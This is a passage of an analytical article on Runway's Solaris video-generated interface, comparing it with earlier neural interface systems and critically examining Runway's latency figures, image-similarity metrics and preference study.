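The general approach is available to other companies through open methods, which have improved quickly since Self Forcing. NVIDIA's overview of work up to June 2026 describes LongLive, which generates up to four minutes of video on one GPU. Its successor, LongLive-2.0, runs on newer hardware and reaches 45.7 frames per second with a 5-billion-parameter model and two denoising steps. *Causal-rCM* (2026) combines teacher forcing with on-policy training and scores 84.63 on VBench with one or two steps, slightly above Self Forcing's score with four. It also turns Cosmos 3, a model for robotics and similar uses, into an interactive world model.

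A system with a high frame rate can still have long delays, as tests by Agarwal and colleagues show. They ran two open systems, StreamDiffusionV2 and Live Avatar, on four H100 GPUs, the same hardware that serves one user of Runway Characters.

| System | GPUs | Resolution | Frames per second | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausVid | 1 | 640 × 352 | 9.4 | 1.3 s |
| Self Forcing, three latents at a time | 1 | 832 × 480 | 17.0 | 0.69 s |
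| Self Forcing, one latent at a time | 1 | 832 × 480 | 8.9 | 0.45 s |
| StreamDiffusionV2, four steps | 4 | 512 × 512 | 30.2 | 2.18 s |
| StreamDiffusionV2, one step | 4 | 512 × 512 | 57.2 | 0.34 s |
| Live Avatar, three steps | 4 | 384 × 704 | 42.3 | 1.13 s |
| Runway Characters | 4 | 704 × 1088 | 24.8 | 0.29 s |

The delays aren't strictly comparable. Those for CausVid and Self Forcing run from the start of generation to the first frames. The others run from the arrival of an input to the frames that use it, and exclude time spent on the network and, for Characters, in the voice agent. The StreamDiffusionV2 figures are partly estimates. Runway chose the tests and didn't compare picture quality.

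The four-step version of StreamDiffusionV2 produces more frames per second than Characters but takes over seven times as long to respond, because it splits the network's layers among its GPUs. Each GPU runs its own layers and passes the frames to the next. Finished frames come out at a steady rate, but a new input has to go through every GPU before it affects the video. In Characters, three GPUs share the work on every layer, so each group of frames finishes sooner, and the fourth GPU does the decoding.

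Characters also shows that cutting the number of steps may not be enough. Its model has about 57 billion parameters, and at 24 frames per second it needs more arithmetic than a single H100 can do even at its theoretical peak. Even with only four denoising steps, the original software generated only 16.4 frames per second on four GPUs, and Runway had launched the product on eight. The engineers found that 29% of the time was spent repeating the same operations on frames already in the cache. They changed the software to do that work once, when a frame enters the cache. Together with a few smaller changes, this raised the rate to 24.5 frames per second.

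These results suggest that Solaris could easily generate 24 frames per second at 720p. Characters comes close to that resolution, and GWM Worlds 2 already runs at it. Solaris's response time is harder to infer from either system. Characters waits for speech, and the GWM Worlds 2 demo uses prompts prepared in advance, whereas Solaris may need its language model to interpret a click before it can show the right frame.

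## Had interfaces been generated without code before?

Neural networks had generated interfaces before Runway launched Solaris, although an investor claimed at the launch that video models had never served as interfaces. *NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on recordings of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The network drew a desktop frame by frame, and anyone could use that desktop online in 2025. Flipbook, a website made up entirely of generated images, followed in April 2026. The same month, *Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted a video generator to imitate terminals and desktops.

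Runway mentioned none of these earlier systems in its announcement, although one section of the post is titled "Why Hasn't This Existed Until Now?" The paper does discuss NeuralOS. A narrower version of the investor's claim might still be true, depending on how the earlier systems worked. They differ in whether they generate code or pixels, whether they respond once per click or in every frame, and whether they imitate existing software or make up their own.

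Google's Generative UI and its 2025 prototype of a simulated operating system write code while the user waits, as did Imagine with Claude, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*. Several research models predict the next screen of an existing app, mainly so that an AI agent can preview the result of an action before taking it. *ViMo* (2025) does this for mobile apps with an image model and uses a language model for the text. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) does it for desktop software. *Code2World* (2026) and *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (2026), which introduced the gWorld model, predict the next screen as web code that a browser then displays.

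| System | Date | Output | How often it responds | Imitates existing software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViMo | April 2025 | Image, with text added separately | Each action | Yes |
| Google's prototype | June 2025 | Code | Each click | No |
| NeuralOS | 2025 | Pixels | Every frame | Yes, with one partial exception |
| Imagine with Claude | 2025 | Code | Each request or click | No |
| Generative UI | November 2025 | Code | Once per prompt | No |
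| Code2World, gWorld | February 2026 | Code | Each action | Yes |
| Neural Computers | April 2026 | Pixels | Every frame, from recorded actions | Yes |
| Flipbook | April 2026 | Pixels | Each click, with optional live video | No |
| Solaris | August 2026 | Pixels | Every frame | No |

Of these, only NeuralOS and Solaris draw every frame in response to a live user.

### Writing the code on demand

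In Google's prototype, a small, fast language model writes a new screen in HTML after every click. It receives a fixed set of style rules and a description of the click, including which button the user pressed, which app was open and any text the user had typed. The browser starts displaying the screen before the model finishes writing it. By default, opening the same folder twice could show different files, because the model writes the screen from scratch each time. Shin and colleagues added an option to store finished screens and show the stored copy when the user comes back.

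Anthropic opened Imagine with Claude to subscribers of its Max plan for five days. Claude, the company's language model, worked on a desktop in the browser, using tools that opened windows or replaced pieces of HTML. In *AI desktop in Anthropic's browser*, Wintermeyer describes opening a terminal and listing files that Claude had made up. When Wintermeyer changed a file in the terminal, the change also appeared in the file manager. Claude sometimes failed to remove yellow notes from the desktop, and an analog clock needed three more prompts before it worked. Once the session had used up Claude's working memory of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the user had to start again.

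Generative UI can take a minute or more to write each page. Leviathan and colleagues found that people liked its pages almost as much as sites that human experts had built for the same prompts, though the comparison did not account for generation time.

In both the prototype and Imagine with Claude, a language model decides during the session what a click does, as in Solaris. The main difference is that in the first two systems, the language model writes code and a browser draws the result from it.

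### NeuralOS

NeuralOS draws a 512-by-384-pixel Ubuntu desktop with a home folder, a trash can, a terminal and the Firefox browser. It runs at 18 frames per second on one H100 GPU. Rivard and colleagues describe it with almost the same formula as Solaris, but without the text prompt, $c_t$. In NeuralOS, a double-click opens the home folder because it did so in the training recordings, and users can't change that behavior with a text prompt.

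Two networks produce each frame. A recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size memory from one frame to the next, tracks things like open applications and hidden windows. A diffusion model then draws the frame in two denoising steps. The recurrent network has 2.2 billion parameters, and the diffusion model has 263 million. The researchers had first tried a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but its memory use grew with the session until the GPU ran out of memory. The recurrent network used about 12 gigabytes however long the session lasted.

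The researchers also retrained DIAMOND, a model for imitating video games, on the same desktop recordings. Its picture became badly distorted as soon as a folder opened, and a version with extra training against accumulating errors still couldn't launch applications. After the same two days of training, NeuralOS could open and close a game but not yet the folder. Recent frames of a video game usually show most of what a model needs to generate the next one, but the next frame of a desktop may depend on something the user did much earlier.

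The training data came from about 2,000 sessions in which Claude explored the desktop and 120,000 sessions of random mouse and keyboard activity, each 30 seconds long. When trained on Claude's sessions alone, the model learned to close a window when the pointer moved toward its close button, even without a click, presumably because Claude rarely moved the pointer there without clicking. The random sessions helped the model distinguish moving the pointer from clicking.

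**Where is the pointer?** Drawing the pointer in the right place was surprisingly difficult. The model works on a latent of 64 by 48 cells, each covering 8 by 8 pixels of the screen. An early version that received the pointer's coordinates only as numbers drew it, on average, 130 pixels off horizontally and 96 vertically. Random guessing gave errors of 175 and 127. Rivard and colleagues then added a map with a value for every cell:

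$$M(i,j) = \exp\left(-\frac{(i - x/8)^2 + (j - y/8)^2}{2}\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the pointer's position in pixels, and $i$ and $j$ are the column and row of a cell. The value is highest near the pointer and fades with distance. If the pointer is at $x = 100$, then $x/8$ is 12.5, and columns 12 and 13 get equal values. If it moves two pixels to the right, column 13 gets a higher value than column 12. The map can therefore show movements much smaller than a cell. With the map, the errors fell to 1.6 and 1.4 pixels. The early version was also trained less, so the map may not explain the whole improvement, but the gap is very large.

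NeuralOS was less reliable at showing what a click does. To test this, the researchers grouped large screen changes into 73 kinds and tested ten examples of each. NeuralOS got 37.7% right, compared with 1.4% for always guessing the same kind. That understates its ability, because the time an application takes to open varies. Firefox can take 20 or 30 frames, so NeuralOS may show the right window slightly early or late and be marked wrong. In a separate test that allowed for the delay, its pictures of applications opening and closing closely matched the real ones.

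Of the NeuralOS tests, the memory test is the most relevant to Solaris, because remembering a closed folder is like remembering a shopping cart that has gone off the screen. The researchers created a folder, closed the file manager and reopened it later. In the training data, this sequence appeared only with a gap of eight frames. After 256 frames, or about 14 seconds at the model's speed, NeuralOS showed the folder in 62% of cases. When no folder had been created, it correctly showed none in 98% of cases.

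So the model can retain a folder for longer than the 64 frames it processed at once in training, but it lost more than a third of them. Recall was no better after 64 frames (52%) or 128 (60%), which suggests that the memory doesn't fade with time. The failure may happen when the model first records the folder or when it redraws it. Either would be unacceptable to a shopper, because items would disappear from the cart within seconds.

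NeuralOS looks more convincing than these scores suggest. People who watched its clips of up to 20 seconds next to recordings of the real desktop did only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. The researchers cropped the bottom of the screen in part of this test because the figure for free disk space kept fluctuating. NeuralOS also can't reliably show the characters that a user types in the terminal. Training took about 23,000 GPU hours and produced a low-resolution desktop with four applications.

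Rivard and colleagues also added the video game Doom to NeuralOS without installing it on the computer they recorded. They pasted a Doom icon onto screenshots of the desktop, inserted made-up double-clicks on the icon, and spliced in recordings of the game along with the player's inputs. Each sequence ended with the Escape key and a return to the desktop. After training on these sequences, NeuralOS could launch Doom, respond to the controls and close it.

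### Neural Computers

Zhuge and colleagues, from Meta AI and KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, hope to eventually replace the computer itself with a neural network that holds the programs and memory. For their much more limited prototypes, they adapted Wan2.1, an openly available video generator, into separate models of a terminal and a desktop. The terminal model gets a first frame and a written description, and the desktop model gets recorded mouse and keyboard actions. Each then generates the video that should follow.

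No one used the models live. A user who saw the pointer drift would move the mouse to compensate, but a recording continues unchanged. The results therefore don't show how well the models would work as interfaces, though they help explain what is easy or hard for a video generator.

The desktop model also had trouble placing the pointer. With coordinates alone, it placed the pointer correctly 8.7% of the time, and a more elaborate numerical encoding raised this to 13.5%. Accuracy reached 98.7% when the researchers drew the pointer at the right position for each frame and fed those images to the model. NeuralOS solved the problem in a similar way, with a map that marks the position on a grid instead of only giving it in numbers. These two results suggest that bare coordinates would be a poor way for Solaris to receive a drag.

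Where the actions entered the network also mattered. The researchers compared the generated frames with real ones after each click, scroll or key press, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A model that used the actions only to adjust its input scored 0.746, although the researchers stopped its training about halfway. A model that had access to the actions inside its layers scored 0.863. Describing an action as "type this text" instead of a series of key presses helped only slightly, and text on the desktop stayed smeared with both methods.

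To train the desktop model, the researchers had about 110 hours of Claude carrying out tasks and about 1,400 hours of random activity. Claude's sessions proved more useful. The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet video distance, which is lower when generated videos are more like real ones. The model trained on Claude's sessions scored 14.7, while models trained on slow and fast random activity scored 20.4 and 48.2.

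This doesn't necessarily contradict NeuralOS, which needed random sessions to learn that a click, and not the movement before it, closes a window. A video can look very much like the real desktop even if the model has learned the wrong cause for a window closing. For an interface, it is probably safest to use both kinds of data, mainly purposeful sessions for common behavior, with some random ones for unusual cases.

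Zhuge and colleagues measured the accuracy of the terminal model's text by running text-recognition software on real and generated frames. Character accuracy rose from 3% to 54% during training, with most of the gain in the first two-thirds. Only 31% of lines matched exactly. Some errors may come from the recognition software, but the result is still far too inaccurate for a terminal, where one wrong letter can refer to a different file. As drawing, the result is better than the score suggests, because the original video generator produced almost nothing legible.

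The researchers also asked video models to show a terminal solving simple arithmetic problems. On 100 problems, their own model got 4% right, Google's Veo 3.1 got 2% and OpenAI's Sora 2 got 71%. When they rewrote the prompts for their model, a step they call reprompting, its score rose to 83% without any change to the model.

Zhuge and colleagues warn against concluding that the model had learned to calculate. A rewritten prompt can contain strong hints, or even another system's answer. Training had also given the model practice at copying answers, because about half of its arithmetic captions included the correct one. The researchers therefore take the jump mainly as evidence that the model follows its prompt and can draw what the prompt specifies. They suspect that Sora 2 may score high because a language model solves the problem before the video model starts.

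This supports Runway's decision to pair its video model with a language model. If a shopper puts $80 shoes and a $45 shirt in the cart, a video model on its own might draw any believable total. A language model could work out that the total is $125, or get it from an ordinary program, and write it into the prompt, but the video model would still have to draw the number correctly. Even after reprompting, 17% of the answers in the arithmetic test were wrong. Those clips lasted only about five seconds, while a cart total has to stay correct until the shopper has paid.

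The test also suggests that the prompts would need a lot of detail. Zhuge and colleagues tried three styles of caption for the same terminal recordings. The most literal style, which spelled out the text, colors and formatting on the screen, gave clearly closer matches than a general summary. For a page with forty product names and prices, the language model might have to write out all forty and their positions. A prompt like that is close to HTML, which a browser would display without spelling mistakes.

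### Flipbook

Flipbook comes closer than NeuralOS to Runway's idea of an interface that doesn't copy existing software. Zain Shah, Eddie Jiao and Drew Carr created it, and another developer had started an open-source version by 23 April 2026 (ecosyste.ms, 2026). A visitor types a topic and gets an illustrated page about it. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Apple’s HyperCard comes back to life*, the system analyzes the exact part of the picture the visitor clicks, predicts what they want to know and generates another page. Clicking on a car's engine leads to a page about the engine, even though no one made a link there.

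In Flipbook, an image model draws the whole page, including the text, according to the creators' description quoted in beSpacific's *Flipbook*. The information comes from a web search and from what the image model already knows. Visitors can also turn on live video, which uses a system based on the video generator LTX to animate the page and blend it into the next one. The live video button failed to connect for Fast Company's reporter. So a public interface had used a video model before Solaris, but mostly to animate pages that an image model had made.

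Users reported mixed results when they checked Flipbook's accuracy. In *Website streamed live directly from a model*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, someone who knew their car's suspension well asked for a diagram with torque figures and found everything correct. Another user asked for the engine bay of a Jeep and got the battery and brake-fluid reservoir on the wrong side. Flipbook's plan for a solar-powered shed had nonsensical wiring, and its diagram of a nuclear reactor joined two coolant loops that should be separate. Someone with a dismantled Mac Pro on their desk found that most of the words were right at first glance but the pictures were wrong.

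These anecdotes come from people who chose to comment, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. In several of them, though, Flipbook named the right things but put them in the wrong places. One user who looked up familiar cities recognized many of the sights but called their relative positions "completely insane". A web search can supply a torque figure or the name of a landmark, but it helps an image model much less with where to put things. If Solaris has the same problem, an online shop it generates could show the correct price next to the wrong shoes.

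Flipbook's pages may also have changed between visits. One user shared a link to a diagram of a small computer and listed its wrong labels. Another opened the link, saw different wrong labels, and guessed that the site had regenerated the picture. Many visitors also complained that the site was slow. It was running on limited hardware, and the person paying for it wrote that they were using their own money.

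### What is new in Solaris?

Alaluf and colleagues at Runway compare Solaris with NeuralOS, ViMo and the Computer-Using World Model. All three were trained to reproduce existing software, so in their view users can only do what that software allows. Solaris has no "reference implementation", an original program that defines the correct response. Instead, a language model determines how the interface behaves during the session, and the video model continuously draws the result.

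The comparison leaves out the systems that most weaken the case for novelty. In Google's prototype and Imagine with Claude, a language model already determined what each click did, with no original program to copy. Flipbook also had no original to copy, and it used no code for its pages. The paper cites none of these three systems. It does cite NeuralOS, which already responded to user input in every frame.

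NeuralOS isn't limited to reproducing what was on the original computer, because it also learned to simulate Doom. Rivard and colleagues see this as evidence that a model can learn an interface from made-up demonstrations of software that doesn't exist. But the gameplay recordings came from a real version of Doom, so only the icon, the launch and the return to the desktop were invented. Adding the game also took new training data. With Solaris, a designer can change what a drag does by changing the prompt, which is much easier than producing thousands of fake recordings.

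Solaris may partly depend on existing software too. Alaluf and colleagues write that its video model has learned how both interfaces and physical environments respond. The most obvious way to learn how interfaces respond is from recordings of real apps and websites, although Runway hasn't disclosed its training data. If it did use such recordings, Solaris would still have no single program to copy, but it would have learned what buttons and menus do from coded interfaces.

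Solaris's combination of features seems to be new. None of the earlier systems let a user drag an object through a realistic scene and see it respond in every frame while a language model interpreted the drag. Solaris also aims for 720p, which has 4.7 times as many pixels as the NeuralOS desktop. The investor could have made a more defensible claim that Solaris was the first large video generator to become a live interface without imitating a particular program. Even that is hard for outsiders to check because Runway hasn't released Solaris, while Rivard and colleagues published NeuralOS's code and trained models.

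Solaris is also harder to test because it has no original to copy. Rivard and colleagues could measure an error of 1.6 pixels because they knew where the pointer should be, and they could count lost folders because a real desktop would have kept them. When a Solaris user drags a flame onto a piece of cloth, there is no correct frame to compare with the result. Runway instead showed people two versions of an interaction and asked which they preferred.

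## What do Runway's two experiments show?

Runway published two experiments with Solaris: the preference study and a test of the company's claim about code. In the second, language models tried to rebuild interfaces from screenshots, and Runway measured how far the results differed from the originals. That experiment did not involve Solaris.

### Rebuilding an interface from a screenshot

Alaluf and colleagues collected 30 images, ranging from plain web pages to picture-heavy pages and natural images. Runway's post shows a product page, an event poster and a photo of a kitchen. The language models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which span about two years of progress. Each model received one screenshot and wrote code to reproduce it. Runway then compared the resulting page with the original.

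Every model's version differed from the original, and the differences grew as the images became more complex, from plain pages to natural images. Runway charts the scores but doesn't discuss their size in the text. It concludes that language can't represent rich visual detail accurately, so turning an interface into code loses information.

### How Runway measured the difference

Runway used two measures. The older one, structural similarity or SSIM, compares two pictures through a small window that moves across both of them. At each position, the score is:

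$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the contents of the window in the two pictures. Their average brightnesses are $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, and the variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ measure contrast. The covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places in both pictures. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the result stable when the other numbers are close to zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over all positions. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that this score reaches 1 only when the two pictures are identical.

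SSIM is strict about position. Suppose a shirt has stripes one pixel wide that alternate between brightness levels of 100 and 150. The average is 125 and the variance is 625. If a rebuilt page shows the same shirt one pixel to the right, every light stripe lands on a dark one, and the covariance becomes −625. With the usual constants ($C_1 \approx 6.5$ and $C_2 \approx 58.5$), the score is:

$$\frac{-1250 + 58.5}{1250 + 58.5} \approx -0.91$$

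The two shirts would look the same to a person. A blank white wall could move by one pixel or fifty and still score 1.

This matters for Runway's result, because photographs contain more fine detail than plain pages. *Dual-grid parameter choice method with application to image deblurring*, a 2025 paper on sharpening blurred images, reports a test of this effect on 230 photographs. Shifting a photograph by less than a pixel changed its SSIM considerably, but the same shift had much less effect after smoothing. According to *CSIM* (2024), SSIM also misses small, local changes against a broad, uniform background. A wrong price on a mostly white page is that kind of change. So SSIM can score photographs too low and plain pages too high, and part of the decline Runway found may come from the measure.

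The result also depends on which version of SSIM Runway used, and Runway doesn't specify this. Venkataramanan and colleagues call SSIM a "bendable ruler" because common implementations differ. The recommended procedure first shrinks large pictures until the shorter side is 256 pixels. On a 720p screenshot, that would reduce letters 14 pixels high to about 5 pixels, and many spelling mistakes would then hardly affect the score.

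Runway's second measure allows for things that have moved. It uses DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DINOv3*. The model learned from a huge collection of images without human labels. It divides a picture into patches and describes each one with a list of numbers, called features, and patches with similar content get similar features. Runway takes each region of the original and finds the most similar region anywhere in the rebuilt page. It explains this only in words, but the usual calculation would be:

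$$\text{Match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}$$

Here, $f_1$ to $f_N$ are the features of the original's $N$ regions, and $g_j$ are the features of a region in the rebuilt page. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If a model moves a shop's menu from the left side to the right, SSIM falls sharply, but every part of the menu still has a good match.

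Matching also has flaws, which would make the rebuilt pages look better than they are. If the original shows four identical pairs of shoes and the rebuilt page shows one, all four can match that one pair. The score doesn't drop when the model adds something to the page, because the calculation starts only from regions of the original. Siméoni and colleagues also report that DINOv3 has more trouble learning to link written characters to their meaning, so garbled text might still count as a fairly good match. If the matching scores fell as clearly as the SSIM scores, small shifts can't explain the whole decline, but Runway doesn't discuss the two measures separately in its text.

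### Is code responsible for the loss?

The experiment shows that these models made imperfect copies, but Runway draws the broader conclusion that the conversion into code is to blame. If a screenshot comes from a working website, however, code that reproduces it exactly already exists, because a browser used that code to draw the page. Any difference in a rebuilt version must come from the model or from what the model had to work with.

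Runway doesn't say whether the models had the original image files. A developer normally would have them and could display the kitchen photo with one line of code. Without that file, a model would have to build the kitchen out of colored shapes, gradients and shadows, which no human developer would attempt.

Tests of this kind often withhold the image files. *ScreenCoder* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing pictures with gray placeholders as common practice. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) includes instructions for one such test, which require the model to use the same placeholder file for every picture on the page. Such a page would lose most of its visual detail however well the model wrote the code, and a page with more pictures would lose more. ScreenCoder avoids this problem by cutting the pictures out of the screenshot and putting them back in the finished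 page. If Runway's models could have done the same but didn't, the result partly reflects how they approached the task. If they couldn't, the test itself caused much of the decline.

*Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task closer to a developer's job. The models were given the images, icons, videos and fonts along with pictures of the finished pages. An AI judge compared each part of the result with the original and scored the match out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got the best score for single pages on a desktop screen, 63.3, and larger, denser designs scored lower. So Runway is right that today's models lose a lot when they turn a design into code, even when they have the files.

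The models misaligned parts of the page, got sizes and colors wrong, and relied too much on file names when choosing pictures. A careful developer could correct all of these translation errors in HTML, so they don't show that the detail is impossible to express in code.

Runway's argument is more convincing when the design exists only as a single flat picture, such as a showroom generated by an image model. There is no separate file for the shirt and no picture of the wall behind it. To make the shirt draggable on a coded page, someone has to cut it out and fill the hole it leaves. Solaris can start from the flat picture and generate the wall as the shirt moves. This would save real work, but the reconstruction test didn't measure this benefit because it covered only how the picture looked, not how it responded.

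### A perfect score for a page that does nothing

A web page that only displayed the original screenshot would score about 1 on both measures in Runway's test, higher than every model, even though none of its buttons would work. Runway warns that small changes to text or layout can alter how an interface behaves, but it didn't test the rebuilt pages by clicking anything in them.

*UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did test behavior. The researchers gave six models screenshots from 95 web apps and asked for working versions, without explaining what any button should do. In one example, two models rebuilt the same online shop. After two clicks on "Add to Cart", the version by Claude Sonnet 4.6 updated its counter and carried the items over to the cart page. The version by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview looked more like the original, but its cart didn't update.

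The overall scores followed the same pattern. Gemini came first for appearance, with 73.2 out of 100, but scored only 8.1 for interactions. Claude came first for interactions, with 36.8. The interaction score gives a weight of 1 to changes on the screen, such as opening a menu, 2 to changes in the data, and 3 to anything the app must remember from page to page. Suppose a shop needs one of each. If its menu works, its product list half works and its cart fails, it earns 1 + 1 + 0 points out of 6, or 33%.

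Nearly all the models did worst on the cart. On behavior that has to carry over between pages, the best model scored 15.8 and the other five scored 3.5 or less. A language model usually assigned the labels from the apps' code and screenshots, but its overall scores closely followed those of people who had used a sample of the apps. The results suggest that an interface's appearance is a poor guide to whether it works. They also show that a shop may not work when a language model writes its code, but they aren't evidence that Solaris does better, because it has no published score for keeping a cart correct.

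### Does Solaris avoid the loss?

Runway didn't run Solaris on the reconstruction test to check its claim of "no loss". The test would also need changing, because Solaris receives the original picture as its starting frame. It would get a near-perfect score by simply showing that frame, just as the page that displays a screenshot does. A more useful test would leave Solaris running on each of the 30 images, then score its frames after a second, ten seconds and a minute.

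Those later frames would probably lose some detail because video models usually work on compressed latents, as Runway's other real-time models do. Zhuge and colleagues measured what this compression does to text, as part of their work on imitating terminals. They compressed and restored pictures of a terminal with the encoder and decoder from the video generator Wan2.1, without generating anything new. For text 13 pixels high, the restored pictures had an SSIM of 0.989 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 40.77 decibels. PSNR is another measure of how close two pictures are:

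$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

The MSE is the average squared error in pixel brightness, which ranges from 0 to 255. A score of 40.77 decibels corresponds to an MSE of about 5.4, so a typical pixel is off by about 2.3 levels, which few people would notice. Text 6 pixels high became visibly blurred, but both scores stayed high because most of a terminal is empty background. Runway's SSIM scores can likewise stay high on plain pages when small text is blurred.

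In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) used software that reads text and recognizes faces to test how well compression preserves both. They used only words that the software had read correctly in the original pictures, so a misreading afterward pointed to damage from compression. The image and video encoders and decoders they tested had trouble preserving fine detail, especially when the text or face was small. In Runway's clothing shop, the shopper's face would take up only a small part of a full-length picture, and a slight change could make the shopper look like someone else.

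Solaris might lose less in compression than these systems, and a designer could avoid tiny text. But any loss would add to the mistakes the video model makes when generating each new frame.

### Which version did people prefer?

Runway's second experiment did include Solaris, comparing it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes Claude Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Claude Fable 5 and better at many tasks. For each of 30 interactions, both models started from the same image and received the same request. Solaris generated its response as video, while Claude Opus 5 wrote code. Runway recorded both results and showed them to 250 people.

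The participants made nearly 7,500 comparisons. As 250 times 30 is 7,500, almost everyone probably judged every example once. They answered two questions each time: which result followed the instruction better, and which behaved more naturally within the scene. Runway's paper and post give slightly different results:

| Question | Source | Solaris | Coded version | Equal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
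| Follows the instruction better | Paper | 62% | 25% | 13% | 100% |
| Follows the instruction better | Post | 61% | 24% | 13% | 98% |
| Behaves more naturally | Paper | 72% | 21% | 7% | 100% |
| Behaves more naturally | Post | 71% | 21% | 6% | 98% |

The post's figures don't add up to 100%, probably because Runway dropped the decimals in the post and rounded them in the paper. For example, 61.8%, 24.8% and 13.4% would produce both the post's and the paper's figures for the first result. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

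If the ties in the paper's figures are excluded, Solaris's share of people's choices rises to 71% for following the instruction (62 of every 87) and 77% for natural behavior (72 of every 93).

### How certain are the percentages?

With 7,500 comparisons, the figures look very precise. If every judgment were independent, the standard error, a measure of how much a result would vary by chance if Runway repeated the study, would be:

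$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{7500}} \approx 0.0056$$

This is about 0.6 percentage points. But the judgments aren't independent, because about 250 people watched each pair of recordings. If the coded version of one scene was badly broken, nearly all of them would have chosen Solaris. Their votes would be strong evidence that Solaris won that scene, but little evidence of how it would do on others.

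To estimate how Solaris would do on other interactions of the same kind, the number of examples matters more than the number of votes. Suppose Solaris's share of the vote varies between examples with a standard deviation, $s$, of 25 points. This number is an assumption, since Runway hasn't published separate results for the 30 examples. With $k$ examples, the standard error is then roughly:

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} = \frac{25}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$$

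That is about eight times as large as the first estimate. The 7,500 comparisons would then provide about as much information as 113 independent ones, and the 95% range for Solaris's 62% would be about 53% to 71%, rather than 61% to 63%. Recruiting more people would hardly narrow this range, but testing 120 examples would halve its width.

Even the wider range is far above the coded version's 25%, so Solaris's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But an average can hide large differences between examples. A standard deviation of 25 points could mean, for instance, that Solaris got 87% of the votes in half the examples and 37% in the other half, where the coded version might well have won. A company deciding whether to use Solaris would want to know which interactions it did worse on.

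The calculation also treats the 30 examples as a random sample, but Runway doesn't explain how it chose them. If it mostly picked interactions that suit a video model, the uncertainty about everyday software is larger than these ranges show.

### Were the requests fair to code?

Runway shows two of the requests, and both are closer to special effects than to ordinary app use. In one, the camera turns and tilts from a lighthouse balcony down to waves breaking on rocks. In the other, anything the user clicks floats slowly upward without changing shape.

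A coded page that starts from a single picture has trouble with both. To follow the camera, it needs a view of the rocks that may not be in the original picture. To make a chair float, it has to separate the chair from the room and fill in the floor underneath. A video model routinely makes up missing parts of a scene. These requests are reasonable tests of what Solaris is for, but they would be unusual in a banking app. Code would have had the advantage in sorting forty pairs of shoes by price, because sorting is simple for a program and the page would have to show forty exact prices.

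The result may also depend on how Claude Opus 5 had to work. Runway doesn't say whether the model could run its code, check the output and fix mistakes, or use an image generator to fill in the floor under the chair. Such details can make a large difference. In the tests by He and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 built complete websites with two different programs that let a model edit files and run commands. Its websites passed 49.7% of the functional checks with one program and 23.4% with the other.

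Asking which version behaves "naturally within the scene" also favors a model that learned from video, since most web pages aren't designed to look like a physical place. The question about following the instruction is fairer, and Solaris still won it clearly. But the same people answered both questions about the same recordings, so a more attractive picture might have influenced their judgment of whether the version followed the instruction. Runway could have checked this by having someone record whether the camera reached the waves.

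Runway attributes the preference for Solaris to the video model's understanding of how objects and materials behave. That could be the reason, but the study recorded only which version people preferred. Solaris might also have won because its motion was smoother, because the coded page looked flat, or because some of the code didn't work. A comparison that left out broken pages would help separate these explanations.

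### From watching to using

The participants judged recordings of interactions and, going by Runway's description, didn't operate either version themselves. The study therefore didn't measure how the interfaces feel to use, and a delay is much more noticeable in use than in a recording. Runway doesn't report whether the recordings kept either version's delays.

The study also didn't give people a task to finish. One task might be to find a blue shirt in medium, add two to the cart and check the total. Counting how many people got the order right would show whether an interface works, even if they preferred the look of another one. The task would also require them to read sizes and prices, which neither of the study's questions covered.

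Neither experiment required anyone to use the same interface repeatedly. People may enjoy a floating chair the first time but be tired of it by the twentieth. Repeated use would also show whether the same click keeps having the same effect, which one recording of each response can't establish.

The preference is still good evidence that people watching Solaris and a strong coding model respond to the same visual requests usually think Solaris follows the request better and looks more natural. This is useful for a virtual showroom, a room planner or an interactive lesson, where much of the point is to move things around in a picture. It also shows that, at least in the examples Runway chose, the motion Solaris produces is related to the request and not just attractive.

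Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, after the study. A post listed alongside Kira's *Runway Solaris* (2026), an article on the blog of the software company eesel, describes the model as 20% cheaper than Opus 5 with the same coding quality. Better code alone may not change the lighthouse result much, because the page would still need a picture of the rocks. A harder comparison for Solaris would be a coding model that can call an image or video generator for the parts of the scene that need pictures, while ordinary code handles the cart and the prices.

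## What would people need before they could rely on a generated interface?

Runway says Solaris works best for ambient motion, clicking and dragging, and moving from one scene to another. It lists four weaknesses: text, trust, long sessions, and accessibility and integration with other software. It discusses a fifth problem, cost, separately. A clothing shop that used Solaris could run into all five during one customer's visit.

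### Text

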